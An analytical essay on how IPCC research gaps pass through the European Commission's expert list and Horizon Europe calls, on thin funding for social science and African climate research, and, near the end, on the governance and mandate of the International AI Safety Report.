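In December 2022 the Commission contracted 27 people to identify gaps, with about eight from each of Working Groups I and II and about ten from Working Group III. Gerhard Krinner, a climate scientist at France's national research centre and one of the 27, describes the procedure in *Building up the evidence base for guiding future work programmes*. Commission staff supplied most of his slides. The experts drafted individual reports, met in Brussels and went through peer review. The Commission and a rapporteur then merged the reports, and the experts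 checked the result. One of the Commission's aims was a "more evidence-based approach" to drafting its work programmes.

*The Next Frontier for Climate Change Science* (Bednar-Friedl, Berndes and colleagues, 2024) sorts 52 gaps into eleven clusters, from the physics of the climate to land use, justice and finance. Each gap has one page, which describes it, explains why it matters for policy and marks which of the three Working Groups it concerns. The pages are in random order, with "no prioritisation between or within Clusters".

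The list is partly ranked. The Commission had asked for the most pressing themes, so the experts had already ranked the 52 on the list above everything they left out. They also showed some preferences within the list, describing an "urgent need" to observe and model the ice sheets better but not describing several other gaps that way.

The experts described their recommendations as "inspired by, but not limited to" their experience of writing the sixth report. The page on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, for example, builds on a 2021 report by the US National Academies. The experts added the condition that such research should stay far from deployment and involve no experiments outside the laboratory. No government had to approve the text, and they could share the Commission's aims more openly than they could have in an IPCC chapter. On the page about communication, they hoped that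 clearer messages would inspire policymakers to make "courageous decisions".

This freedom made the pages more useful to a funder than most entries in an IPCC report. The experts explained that researchers had made progress with low clouds over the oceans but still knew too little about others, such as high clouds in the tropics. They said progress was slow because a field campaign usually studies one type of cloud, while a climate model has to represent all of them together. They therefore wanted research on how to use findings about single types to improve models overall.

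A lack of old weather records had limited the IPCC's confidence in early rainfall trends. Probably as much data from before 1950 survives on paper or film as exists in digital form. The experts suggested that school classes could help transcribe it, and that the work could extend to recently recovered African records. They also asked for a way to keep measuring the Atlantic circulation, which carries heat northwards, without relying on short-term grants to individual teams.

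### One gap in three texts

The page on the risks of climate action shows how much a gap can change before it becomes part of a call. The IPCC defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", and includes the consequences of human responses to climate change as well as those of climate change itself. Working Group II's 2022 report also found more evidence of maladaptation, meaning adaptation that backfires, across many sectors and regions. Neither the definition nor the finding specifies what research to do next.

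Bednar-Friedl and colleagues gave examples of both adaptation and emission cuts that cause harm. A town that prepares for heavier rain may leave itself more vulnerable to drought, and biofuel crops may compete with food. Their "core research priority" was a systematic inventory of such risks, quantified where possible. They also wanted better assessment methods, more public awareness, and monitoring of climate measures at local, regional and national scale.

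The third text is a topic on maladaptation in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 8. Climate, Energy and Mobility* (2025). The Commission will accept proposals from 17 November 2026 to 4 March 2027.

| | IPCC | Bednar-Friedl and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | From climate change and from responses to it | From adaptation and from emission cuts | From adaptation |
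| Task for researchers | None set | List the risks and quantify them where possible | Find the causes, study cases, propose corrections, write guidelines |
| Money | None | None | €18 million for about three projects |

Whoever drafted the topic had almost certainly read the 2024 page. Both texts contain the phrase "the most important complex risk feedbacks" and single out feedbacks that may result in "significant constraints on options for climate action". Both also mention a "methodological" toolbox for complex risk assessments, public understanding and "policy awareness". But in the topic, the Commission cites only "the latest IPCC reports" to support its claim that the evidence is scarce. A reader who followed the citation would credit the IPCC with a research agenda that its authors had written for the Commission.

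The Commission dropped the half of the gap that concerned emission cuts, so a team studying biofuels and food would have to seek funding elsewhere. It replaced the inventory with case studies from varied regions and sectors, and it asked for "both qualitative and quantitative" understanding where the experts had asked for numbers. It also added practical products, including guidelines for avoiding maladaptation and entries in EU databases. The finished topic is narrower than the gap, easier to budget for, and closer to the needs of officials writing adaptation plans.

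### A topic that leaves the choice to applicants

The Commission took a different approach with its €45 million topic on Earth system science, which lets applicants choose any gap within Working Group I's subject. The topic text, reproduced on the EU's research results website CORDIS as *Closing knowledge gaps on Earth system science*, names Working Group I's volume of the sixth report and *The Next Frontier* as sources of gaps and allows for others. It describes gaps in the IPCC's vocabulary, as cases of "insufficient or divergent evidence, low confidence findings or high uncertainties".

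In return, applicants have to do much of the work that funders' staff normally do when writing a scope. They must identify the gap, explain how their project would advance the science and why the result would matter for policy, and explain why recent and current research is "unlikely to sufficiently address the issue". A team that wanted to study high tropical clouds, for instance, would have to review existing field campaigns and models and show which questions these will leave unanswered.

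This last requirement addresses the problem that any list of gaps goes out of date. Working Group I stopped accepting papers in January 2021, and the Commission acknowledged that science had since advanced and raised new questions. The requirement also helps reviewers avoid funding work that other people will do anyway. But applicants have an incentive to play down what their rivals are doing, so it depends on reviewers who know the field well enough to notice.

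Applicants must also avoid subjects that other topics in the 2025 and 2026–27 work programmes cover prominently. In 2027, for example, the Commission plans to spend €18 million on extreme events and €25 million on natural sources and sinks of carbon. The open topic is therefore useful for subjects that have no topic of their own, including gaps that the Commission's staff overlooked or thought less urgent.

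The open topic is the largest of the work programme's thirteen on climate science, with 18 per cent of their combined €250 million. The Commission expects to fund about seven projects at €5–9 million each, so a single project should receive several times the total shared by the ten British projects on 1.5°C. Applications opened on 18 December 2025. Short proposals were due on 15 April 2026, and full proposals are due on 8 October 2026.

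Some of the money would probably have gone to Earth system science without the sixth report. The European Space Agency lists the same deadlines for the topic and promotes it as part of a joint initiative with the Commission that began in 2020, a year before Working Group I published its volume. The initiative has since brought together more than 70 projects worth over half a billion euros.

### Other topics that mention the IPCC

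At least nine of the thirteen climate-science topics mention the IPCC, but the Commission uses it as a source of gaps in only four. Two of these are the topics on maladaptation and Earth system science. In a third, which provides €15 million for European climate risk assessments, the Commission asks researchers to narrow gaps from the latest IPCC reports, but the main focus is on gaps from a separate EU risk assessment.

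The fourth topic provides €16 million for research on the costs of failing to act on climate change. The Commission cites the IPCC on the urgent need to understand the benefits of rapid emission cuts, and hopes the results will help by "stimulating higher levels of climate ambition". As with the British tender meant to support more ambitious climate diplomacy, applicants can see which answer the funder would like. But the Commission also asks them to compare the cost of inaction with the cost of ambitious action, which leaves room for an unwelcome result.

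Elsewhere the IPCC appears mainly as a user of the research or as a forum. The Commission wants studies of past climates to serve as a basis for IPCC assessments, and it hopes its African programmes will bring more African scientists into the Panel. The 2025 work programme included a topic entitled "Climate simulations data and knowledge for optimal support of IPCC Assessments and International Policy", which CORDIS mentions in the text of a neighbouring topic. These mentions show that the Commission wants its projects to appear in the next assessment, but they are not evidence that the last one influenced the choice of subject.

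A topic can also resemble a page of *The Next Frontier* without citing it. Bednar-Friedl and colleagues listed a gap on "assessing the performance of climate policy instruments", and the Commission gave a €9 million topic for 2027 nearly the same title. The experts wanted researchers to combine the many existing evaluations of climate policies into rigorous reviews, but the Commission mostly wants new statistical studies of European policies, especially in sectors outside the EU's main carbon market. Anyone who counted matching titles would record this gap as funded, though much of the work the experts asked for remains undone.

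Two further facts limit how much credit the list deserves. Krinner's slides present it as "good news" that the 2023–24 work programme already covered some of the gaps, but this means that the Commission had found those gaps without the list. Other topics respond to events since the sixth report. In one on climate monitoring, for example, the Commission asks applicants to help make up for American cuts to observation networks.

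Governments could also influence the calls after the list of gaps was written. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Climate, Energy and Mobility* (2025), in its draft of 8 August 2025, carries a notice that the text is for discussion with member states. Another draft from October carries the same notice, and the Commission adopted the final version two months later. The IPCC's gaps therefore passed through a panel of experts, the Commission's staff and national officials before they reached applicants, and each group could drop or change them.

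### Five years from report to proposal

The Earth system topic draws on Working Group I's volume, so its delay runs from August 2021.

| Time since the volume | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | April 2022 | Working Group III publishes the last of the three volumes |
| 16 months | December 2022 | The Commission contracts its experts |
| 30 months | February 2024 | The Commission publishes *The Next Frontier* |
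| 52 months | December 2025 | The Commission adopts the work programme and opens the topic |
| 56 months | April 2026 | Short proposals are due |
| 62 months | October 2026 | Full proposals are due |
| About 70 months | Mid-2027 | The first projects could start |

The last date is an estimate. The Commission normally aims to sign grants within eight months of the final deadline, so it would sign these by June 2027. Research projects of this size commonly last about four years, so most of their papers would appear between 2029 and 2031. By then the evidence in the sixth report would be eight to ten years old.

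The longest single wait was the 22 months between the list and the adopted work programme. Part of the earlier delay arose because the Commission treated the whole report at once and did not consult Working Group I's authors until Working Groups II and III had finished. This let the experts write pages that crossed the boundaries between the groups, but it added some months of delay for gaps in physical science that had been public since 2021.

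Most of this research will come too late for the seventh report. The Grantham Institute's *Exploring research priorities for the IPCC Seventh Assessment Report* (2025) summarises a meeting of British climate researchers at Imperial College London in May 2025. The Panel had not then agreed on cut-off dates for the three Working Groups, but the Institute expected them to be between mid-2027 and early 2028. A project that started in June 2027 would have between a few weeks and about eight months to produce a paper. For the IPCC's special report on cities, researchers had to submit papers by 1 April 2026, two weeks before even the short proposals were due in Brussels. The maladaptation projects will probably start later, towards the end of 2027.

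The researchers at Imperial concluded that, with so little time, people should redirect existing projects. They also worked from a different document, the outlines of the seventh report, which governments had approved by then. They went through the planned chapters and asked what evidence each would need. Several of the needs they identified, such as research on the risks of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C and better modelling of abrupt change, also appear in *The Next Frontier*. The older list was therefore still useful in 2025, though most projects that address its gaps will have to wait for an eighth report.

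Missing the seventh report matters less if the research is useful anyway, as a better rainfall model would be to people planning flood defences. But one of the Commission's stated aims for the Earth system topic is that future assessments should rest on the most up-to-date evidence. The research most likely to help the seventh report is research the Commission paid for before it published the list.

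### Authors, advisers and applicants

A European climate scientist can write part of an IPCC report, advise the Commission on the gaps and then apply for money to fill them. The 27 experts included a co-chair from each Working Group in the sixth cycle: Valérie Masson-Delmotte, Hans-Otto Pörtner and Jim Skea. The Panel elected Skea chair in July 2023, before the list was finished. The 27 also included Jochem Marotzke, who had led a discussion group at the 2014 workshop in Bern.

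These experts are the people a funder would want to ask, and they know which gaps are hard to close for good reasons, but they also have interests in the answers. In the pages on rainfall and on the Atlantic circulation, they recommended experiments with very-high-resolution climate models, which only a few large centres can afford to run. Other pages propose improvements to integrated assessment models, and several of the 27 experts, including Keywan Riahi and Volker Krey, work with such models. According to Krinner's slides, European models produced 75 per cent of the scenarios in Working Group III's report. For 2027 the Commission has set aside €24 million for better climate scenarios, though it will also consider alternatives to these models.

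Many climate scientists outside these centres also think that models need finer resolution, and the list includes many subjects, such as social movements and financial regulation, in which modellers have little stake. It would therefore be unfair to infer that the experts were acting out of self-interest. But the 27 were about one in thirty of the sixth report's roughly 800 authors, and the Commission, which chose them, describes them as European scientists. Someone who thought the money would do more good in observation than in computing, or in another part of the world, had less chance of being heard.

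The Commission unit that managed *The Next Frontier* is also the EU's official contact for the IPCC. It organises the Commission's comments on draft reports and leads its delegation to the Panel's meetings, according to the Commission's website. The Commission writes there that it comments on the reports "to ensure their alignment with the European Green Deal", the EU's plan to become climate-neutral. This is a strange aim for reports that must be neutral on policy, though outsiders can check in the published review comments whether IPCC authors accepted that aim.

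EU-funded projects also contributed to about 10 per cent of the publications cited in the sixth report, and Krinner's slides list the EU as the second most acknowledged funder. The Commission uses these figures to show that its funding matters, and they give it a reason to prefer research that IPCC authors are likely to cite.

Several safeguards limit the advantage that advisers have as applicants. The Commission published the list 22 months before the Earth system topic opened, so every applicant could read it in advance. In that topic, reviewers assess the short proposals blind, so applicants may not name their organisations or staff. The Commission also encourages researchers new to Horizon Europe. Applicants choose which gap to address, so a gap that an adviser favours has no formal advantage over the others. EU financial rules also allow the Commission to reject applicants who helped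 to prepare the documents for a call, if their involvement distorts competition and no milder remedy would work.

The Commission's own Joint Research Centre may take part in the projects on extreme events and on carbon sinks only as an unpaid or associated partner, and it may not help prepare the proposals. The specific conditions of the Earth system topic contain no such rule for the 27 experts. Banning their institutes would probably do more harm than good, since it would exclude many of Europe's strongest climate research groups.

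Blind review covers only the first stage, and in a small field a specialist may still recognise a rival's model from a description of its methods. It also comes too late to affect which subjects got onto the list or into a topic of their own. To judge whether the experts' interests influenced those choices, outsiders would need to know who proposed what. *The Next Frontier* names the 27 experts together at the front but not on the individual pages, and its guide for readers explains the random order without mentioning their own research interests. If one of their institutes wins a grant in 2027, nobody outside the process will be able to tell whether its scientist wrote the page on the subject that the project addresses.

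## Adaptation, social science and African research: gaps named but thinly funded

The European Commission's experts chose 52 gaps, but the sixth report contains thousands. For *Knowledge and data gaps in the IPCC's AR6 reports*, Roberts, Craig and colleagues (2023) searched the report for passages that pair a word such as "data" or "evidence" with one such as "lack" or "scarce", and found about 10,000. Debra Roberts co-chaired Working Group II.

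| Part of the sixth cycle | Passages found | Chapters with a section on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Special reports | 2,200 | 13 of 18 |
| Working Group I | 2,900 | 8 of 12 |
| Working Group II | 3,000 | 9 of 27 |
| Working Group III | 1,800 | 14 of 17 |

The search missed phrases such as "more research is needed" and probably picked up some passages that do not describe a gap. The largest group of gaps it found concerned responses to climate change, such as how well an adaptation works and what it costs. Few concerned vulnerability and exposure, meaning who is likely to suffer harm and why. This may be because researchers understand that subject well, or because too few of them study it to identify many gaps.

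Studies of grants and papers suggest that research on responses to climate change, and the social science it needs, is still not well funded, despite the gaps the IPCC has identified. The studies' data end between 2018 and 2020, so they test how funders responded to the earlier reports but not to the sixth.

### The social science of cutting emissions

Overland and Sovacool, in *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), used Dimensions, a commercial database of 4.3 million research grants worth $1.3 trillion from 333 funders in 37 countries. They searched grant titles and summaries for climate terms, once with 9 keywords and once with 89, to get a low and a high estimate. Climate research received between 2.4 and 4.6 per cent of all the grant money from 1990 to 2018. Averaging the two searches, they estimated that $40 billion went to climate research in the natural and technical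 sciences and $4.6 billion to climate research in the social sciences and humanities.

Much of that social science concerned adaptation, disasters or past climates. To find out how much concerned cutting emissions, Overland and Sovacool and their assistants read the descriptions of a random sample of 1,500 social science grants. They counted a grant if at least a third of the project was about cutting emissions, whatever its quality. They estimated the total at $393 million, which they gave as 5.21 per cent of climate research funding and 0.12 per cent of all research funding.

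The $393 million does not match the reported percentages. By the study's own totals, it is less than 1 per cent of climate funding and about 0.03 per cent of all funding. The study may have reported the dollars found in its sample but scaled up the percentages to all grants, in which case the full sum would be about $1.6 billion. Even on the highest figure, the social science of cutting emissions received only about 5 per cent of climate funding, very little for a subject on which most climate policy depends.

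The database covers only competitive grants, but China, France and Germany pay for much of their research through basic funding to institutes, and it is hard to tell which subjects that money supports. The choice of keywords also affects the estimates. UArctic, a network of northern universities, estimated in 2017 that climate research received only about 1.7 per cent of research grants. Overland and Sovacool also declared that, as social scientists, they have an interest in more money for social science.

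Overland and Sovacool answer the objection that physical science costs more by pointing out that the average climate grant was slightly larger in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. They add that natural scientists may run more expensive projects because they have more money. Their reply leaves out the most expensive items, such as satellites, research ships and centres like the Hadley Centre, which governments mostly fund outside competitive grants. The true gap in spending is therefore probably wider than the database suggests, with more of it due to the price of equipment.

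### Where the papers are

Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A topography of climate change research*, mapped more than 400,000 papers from the Web of Science. A computer program sorted the papers into 140 topics by finding words that tend to occur together in abstracts. The social sciences accounted for about 10 per cent of the papers, close to the 10 per cent of funding that Overland and Sovacool estimated they received. The two studies sort disciplines differently, and the similar shares do not establish whether few grants led to few papers or the reverse.

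Critics had often accused the IPCC of neglecting social science. Callaghan and colleagues checked this by dividing each discipline's share of IPCC citations by its share of the climate literature. Social science was under-represented in the third report, but in the fifth its share of citations was 1.32 times its share of the literature. Papers on adaptation were 2.22 times as common in IPCC citations as in the literature. Technical subjects were less well represented, with papers on buildings or biochar more than three times as common in the literature as in IPCC citations.

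IPCC authors had made heavy use of the social science they could find. Callaghan and colleagues concluded that any shortage of social science in IPCC reports comes from "insufficient production or funding", not from IPCC bias. PIK's press release *MCC generates a comprehensive map of climate change research* concluded that including more social science in the reports would require "structural shifts in funding". But Callaghan and colleagues measured papers, not funding, so the point about funding is an inference. The Web of Science also omits many books, small journals and government reports, which probably matter more in social science than in physics.

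Money might also fail to reach these gaps because the people who could fill them don't read about them. Vasileiadou, Heimeriks and Petersen (2011), in *Exploring the impact of the IPCC Assessment Reports on science*, examined papers that cited the first four assessments. They found that each assessment influenced the literature more than the one before, even after allowing for the growth of climate research. The citations came disproportionately from the geophysical sciences and Western countries, although less so over time.

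Vasileiadou and colleagues thought the pattern suggested that many of the references were quite generic. A biologist may cite the IPCC to establish that the world is warming without having read about any of the research gaps it identifies. Citations are therefore poor evidence that anyone took up a research need, but they do suggest that the scientists most familiar with the reports worked in fields and countries that already had the most money.

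### Research on Africa

In the IPCC's sixth assessment report, *Chapter 9* of Working Group II's volume (Trisos, Adelekan and colleagues) assessed research funding itself. It found, with very high confidence, that climate research in Africa faces severe data shortages and inequities in funding and leadership. Research on Africa received 3.8 per cent of the world's climate research funding from 1990 to 2019. Institutions in the EU and North America received 78 per cent of that money, and African institutions 14.5 per cent. The chapter's executive summary says that giving African partners more money and direct control of research "can provide more actionable insights". This is close to a recommendation to funders, but the wording complies with the IPCC's rule on neutrality.

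Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues (2021) published these figures in *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* and knew of no earlier analysis. Two of the colleagues, Christopher Trisos and Nicholas Simpson, also worked on the chapter. A journal accepted the study on 31 August 2021, one day before the IPCC's deadline for accepted papers. As in the British call on 1.5°C, researchers filled a gap in time for the assessment, and some of them then helped to assess the result.

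Overland and colleagues searched a later version of Dimensions, with 521 funders and $1.51 trillion in grants, for climate terms combined with the names of African countries and regions, and found 2,319 projects worth $1.23 billion. A team of five then spent three weeks reading the titles and summaries to remove accidental matches, which halved the total to $620 million. Nobody could check millions of grants for the rest of the world in the same way, so the 3.8 per cent rests on keywords alone. Overland and colleagues call it "at most 3.8%", but the chapter's executive summary leaves out "at most".

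Spread over three decades, $620 million is about $20 million a year for the whole continent. The European Commission's topic on Earth system science alone is worth more than two years of that funding. Adaptation and studies of impacts each received almost 40 per cent of the African money, and cutting emissions received 17 per cent. Adaptation was therefore short of money mainly because the total was so small. Trisos and colleagues had high confidence that how well adaptation in Africa will work at future levels of warming is "largely unknown".

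Overland and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the funding for research on each country and an index of its vulnerability to climate change (*r* = 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Research on South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia and Ghana received the most money. The IPCC singled out Egypt and Nigeria as underfunded for their populations. Research on the Democratic Republic of the Congo received about $7 million in thirty years, although the peatlands of the Congo basin hold nearly 30 billion tonnes of carbon.

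The 14.5 per cent figure is a better measure of who led the research than of who received the money. Overland and colleagues credited each joint project to the country of the institution that led it, and British, EU and North American funders often require the lead institution to be from their own country or region. If a British university passed a third of a grant to partners in Ghana, the whole grant counted as British. The database also includes only one African funder, South Africa's National Research Foundation, and leaves out research that aid agencies and charities fund directly.

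The study offers a rough test of the IPCC's influence. From 2010 onwards, climate topics usually received more than 4 per cent of all research money for Africa, and up to 10 per cent in some years, while the world figure never passed 4 per cent. Overland and colleagues suggest that funders may have been responding to the 2007 report, but rich countries had also promised at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The IPCC reported again in 2014, and governments asked about the African gaps in Lima that December, but Overland and colleagues found no substantial increase in funding from developed countries after 2015.

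### How a thin subject stays thin

Suppose a district in Central Africa has no weather station that reports regularly, as is common in the region. Scientists cannot establish whether its rainfall is changing, so they publish little about it. IPCC authors then have few papers to assess and must give any finding low confidence, a problem weADAPT (2023) describes in a factsheet on the region. Staff at a research agency look for a theme with clear questions, tested methods and several teams able to apply, but find few of these. They judge the subject immature and write a call for proposals on another subject, so the next IPCC authors, six years later, have much the same evidence to assess.

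Overland and colleagues describe the problem for institutions as "chicken-and-egg". Research institutes cannot develop without money, and funders do not know where to send money until the institutes have developed. In cloud research, by contrast, American and British modellers already had strong groups in 1990, so they could describe their gap precisely, propose a way to study it and spend the money well.

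The IPCC's working methods add to the difficulty. According to Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), good African evidence often does not appear in the peer-reviewed journals that IPCC authors favour. The Panel pays for developing-country authors to travel to meetings but not for their time, which universities in richer countries often cover for their own staff. Only 11 per cent of the sixth report's authors came from Africa.

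African scientists are often missing from published research on African climate. *Tracing primary sources of funding* (North, Hastie and colleagues, 2022) covers 12,561 journal articles. Only 42 per cent had an author from an African institution, according to Research Professional News' *Less than half of research papers had African authors*. This matters for which questions get studied, because funders in rich countries usually define the research gaps when they write the terms of a grant.

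There is evidence for each step, but none of these studies followed one subject through the whole cycle, and low funding has other causes. Most African governments spend a very small share of national income on research. In Climate Home News' *Why UN climate science reports have Africa-shaped gaps*, Mithika Mwenda, who leads the Pan African Climate Justice Alliance, said he did not think a lack of finance was the cause, since governments wasted a lot of money on less relevant things.

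The IPCC could also widen what it counts as evidence. In early 2026 it held two workshops at the University of Reading on which kinds of knowledge it can assess under its existing rules, and how. According to the university's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report*, the participants addressed their recommendations to funding bodies as well as to the IPCC.

### CLARE

The Climate Adaptation and Resilience (CLARE) research programme has tried to break this cycle at several points. It has about £110 million in funding from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office and, to a smaller extent, IDRC. It supports research that helps people in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region adapt to climate change, and scientists from those regions lead many of its projects. For comparison, Britain put £145 million into research on removing greenhouse gases between 2021 and 2025.

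CLARE's first contribution to the IPCC was small. From 2019 it paid for seven interns and four chapter scientists, who manage references and help chapter authors. They came from Ghana, South Africa and Zimbabwe and worked on two chapters whose coordinating lead authors, Trisos and Mark New, were at the University of Cape Town. The team gathered scattered African evidence and published it in journals so that IPCC authors could cite it. The study of research funding was one of the results. Roberts called the Africa chapter the clearest and most comprehensive review of the continent in any IPCC report. She co-chaired the Working Group that produced it, and IDRC quoted her while promoting its own grant, but the chapter does use the team's papers.

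This help came three years before the volume appeared, so the sixth report cannot have prompted it. IDRC and the British aid ministry had already run a programme on adaptation in Africa and Asia in the 2010s. As in Britain in 2016, the effect of funding on the assessment is clearer than any effect in the other direction.

CLARE lists fourteen people from its projects as authors or review editors for the seventh report. Six work at African institutions, one of them jointly with a British university, and four work only at British ones. CLARE also pays for chapter scientists to support authors from poorer countries on the IPCC's report on cities, and in October 2025 it helped run training for new reviewers. These posts give African scientists more say in how the IPCC describes gaps. The seventh report will show more clearly whether the projects have produced enough new evidence to close any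 of them.

### Which gaps deserve money

Not all 10,000 gaps are worth funding. At £100,000 each, the most that any of the ten British projects on 1.5°C received, they would cost £1 billion, and many would not change any decision. Roberts and colleagues themselves warned against treating more climate data as the answer to everything, reminding modellers that data are only part of what drives decisions and that "we already know enough to act".

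Some neglected fields would also struggle to spend more money well. Overland and Sovacool cite a review of 4,444 energy studies in which 29 per cent had no research design. They complain that social scientists have studied the Arctic heavily because natural scientists go there, though the region produces few emissions. They want better training as well as more money. The German Research Foundation, by contrast, told the magazine Ensia, in an article that Eco-Business carried as *This surprising fact about research funding*, that it funds proposals for their excellence and has no special initiative for the social science of cutting emissions. That rule is fair to applicants, but it favours subjects that already have strong teams.

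Africa's share of the world's population, almost a fifth, is also not a reliable guide to how much climate research it should get, because some findings, such as those on cloud feedback, are equally useful wherever the research is done. Maize yields in Malawi and heatwave deaths in Lagos need local study, and findings from Europe are a poor substitute. For such local questions, the lack of any link between funding and vulnerability is a stronger criticism than Africa's 3.8 per cent share of funding, although a national vulnerability index hides large differences within countries.

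Overland and colleagues propose that for every dollar funders spend on African climate research at institutions in rich countries, they should spend another at African institutions. This rule would be simple to check. But unless funders first paid for laboratories, staff and administration in countries that have few of them, the money would go to the same few universities in South Africa and Kenya.

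### The American withdrawal

The United States has historically led the world in climate research funding. UArctic warned in 2017 that a shift in one large research economy affects others, though this may go unnoticed for years because the research takes so long. In February 2025 the second Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, and NASA ended its support for the staff of Working Group III, whose co-chair Katherine Calvin was NASA's chief scientist. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

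American scientists can still write for the IPCC because observer organisations may nominate authors, and a group of American universities formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate them. But the US government no longer pays for their travel and staff or comments on drafts on the country's behalf.

The budget matters more for filling gaps. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half and to close the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. By then agencies had already cancelled grants and lost experienced staff, and in December 2025 the administration had announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which develops one of the world's main climate models. A team cannot easily plan ten years of measurements when its funding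 may stop in any year.

Europe, China and Japan have the institutes to take over some of the physical science work, and the European Commission is already asking applicants to help replace lost American observations. Money spent on this replacement work cannot go to new subjects, so thinly funded subjects may have to wait longer.

African research has fewer alternative sources of funding. Governments supply about 98 per cent of the money that Overland and colleagues counted. American funding fell substantially after 2016, when Britain became the largest national funder. Britain cut its aid budget in 2021 and announced in February 2025 that it would cut it again, from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. CLARE depends on that budget. The closure of the American aid agency in 2025 also interrupted a famine early-warning service that published rainfall and harvest data for much of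 Africa. Overland and colleagues suggest that African governments include research funding in their national climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. Few of these governments could replace the foreign money soon, but even modest funding from them would let African scientists study some questions that foreign governments had not chosen.

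## The International AI Safety Report: its mandate and the gaps it names

President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC in January 2026, and the country is also missing from those named as nominating advisers to the latest International AI Safety Report. Its absence makes less difference to the AI report because no government approves any part of it, whereas governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line. The AI report's authors alone decide what to write, including which gaps in the evidence to name.

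### From Bletchley to the second edition

The report began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Governments at the summit declared that the most capable systems, which they called "frontier" AI, pose particular risks. They wanted a shared body of evidence to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

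An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. In October 2025 the team published an update because the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as they wrote in an article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the chair. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026, just before a summit in India. The summits have in effect set the timetable. The two full editions came about a year apart, while the IPCC's come every five to seven years.

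Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They reasoned that analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, would cover AI's wider effects. The narrower scope also left out some gaps in knowledge, as happens when governments drop a topic from the outline of an IPCC report.

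### Who writes it and who may object

More than thirty people write the report, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Most work at universities, research institutes or think tanks. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues list panel members nominated by 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Ukraine, and by the European Union, the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UN.

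The panel has much less power than the delegates at an IPCC session. It gives "technical feedback only", while the report's writers, led by Bengio, have "full discretion over its content". Bengio takes ultimate responsibility for the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor or of the governments that supported it.

This arrangement makes the report quicker to produce and harder for a government to water down. One passage describes how countries may put off safety measures if they think their rivals are not adopting them, and delegates might have argued over that wording for hours. But the arrangement also commits governments to less. A delegation that approves an IPCC summary cannot easily dispute its findings afterwards, whereas any government can ignore the AI report without contradicting itself. Ministers from Britain and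 India wrote forewords to the second edition. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the gaps in the evidence "must be addressed alongside innovation", but he could speak only for his own government.

The writers and reviewers still have interests in the subject. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses, were among 18 industry reviewers. The IPCC publishes its review comments and replies, but Bengio and colleagues mention no plan to do so when they describe the review, so outsiders may be unable to tell what a company asked for.

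Like IPCC authors, the report's writers assess work from their own fields. The report uses a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) led by one of its writers, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bengio and colleagues also describe research on AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, the approach taken by LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded.

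### What the authors may recommend

The report's rule on policy resembles the IPCC's: "It does not make specific policy recommendations." Each section on a risk ends with "Challenges for policymakers", which sets out the trade-offs without choosing between them. On loss of control, for example, Bengio and colleagues explain that keeping AI out of critical settings such as energy grids may reduce its benefits, while allowing it there may increase the danger if safeguards fail. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted something close to this from the IPCC, an account of the policy options and their drawbacks.

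The writers sometimes go beyond description and give advice. On cyberattacks, they write that "Policymakers must therefore strike a careful balance", and say that it should include both limits on the uncontrolled spread of tools for attack and support for open research that strengthens defence. This advice is so general that few governments would object to it.

The report's mandate goes further than the IPCC's, which leaves open whether assessments should guide research. Bengio and colleagues state that, where uncertainty is high, they identify "evidence gaps to guide future research". A funder who uses the report to choose research topics is therefore using it as intended.

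Bengio is more direct in interviews, as Edenhofer was about carbon removal in 2014. Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He also said an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Transformer noted that he was then speaking as a researcher, not as chair.

### The evidence dilemma

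Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Several AI companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. Their tests neither proved nor ruled out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI described its decision as a "precautionary approach".

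Climate policy has a similar problem. In 2001, the Bush administration cited incomplete science when it refused to limit emissions. But the physics of clouds had not changed since 1990, so researchers could build on earlier measurements. Evidence about AI, by contrast, can lose its value while governments wait, so more time does not necessarily bring more usable evidence. Early studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons mostly found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues write that these studies "have quickly become outdated", because people now have access to more capable models.

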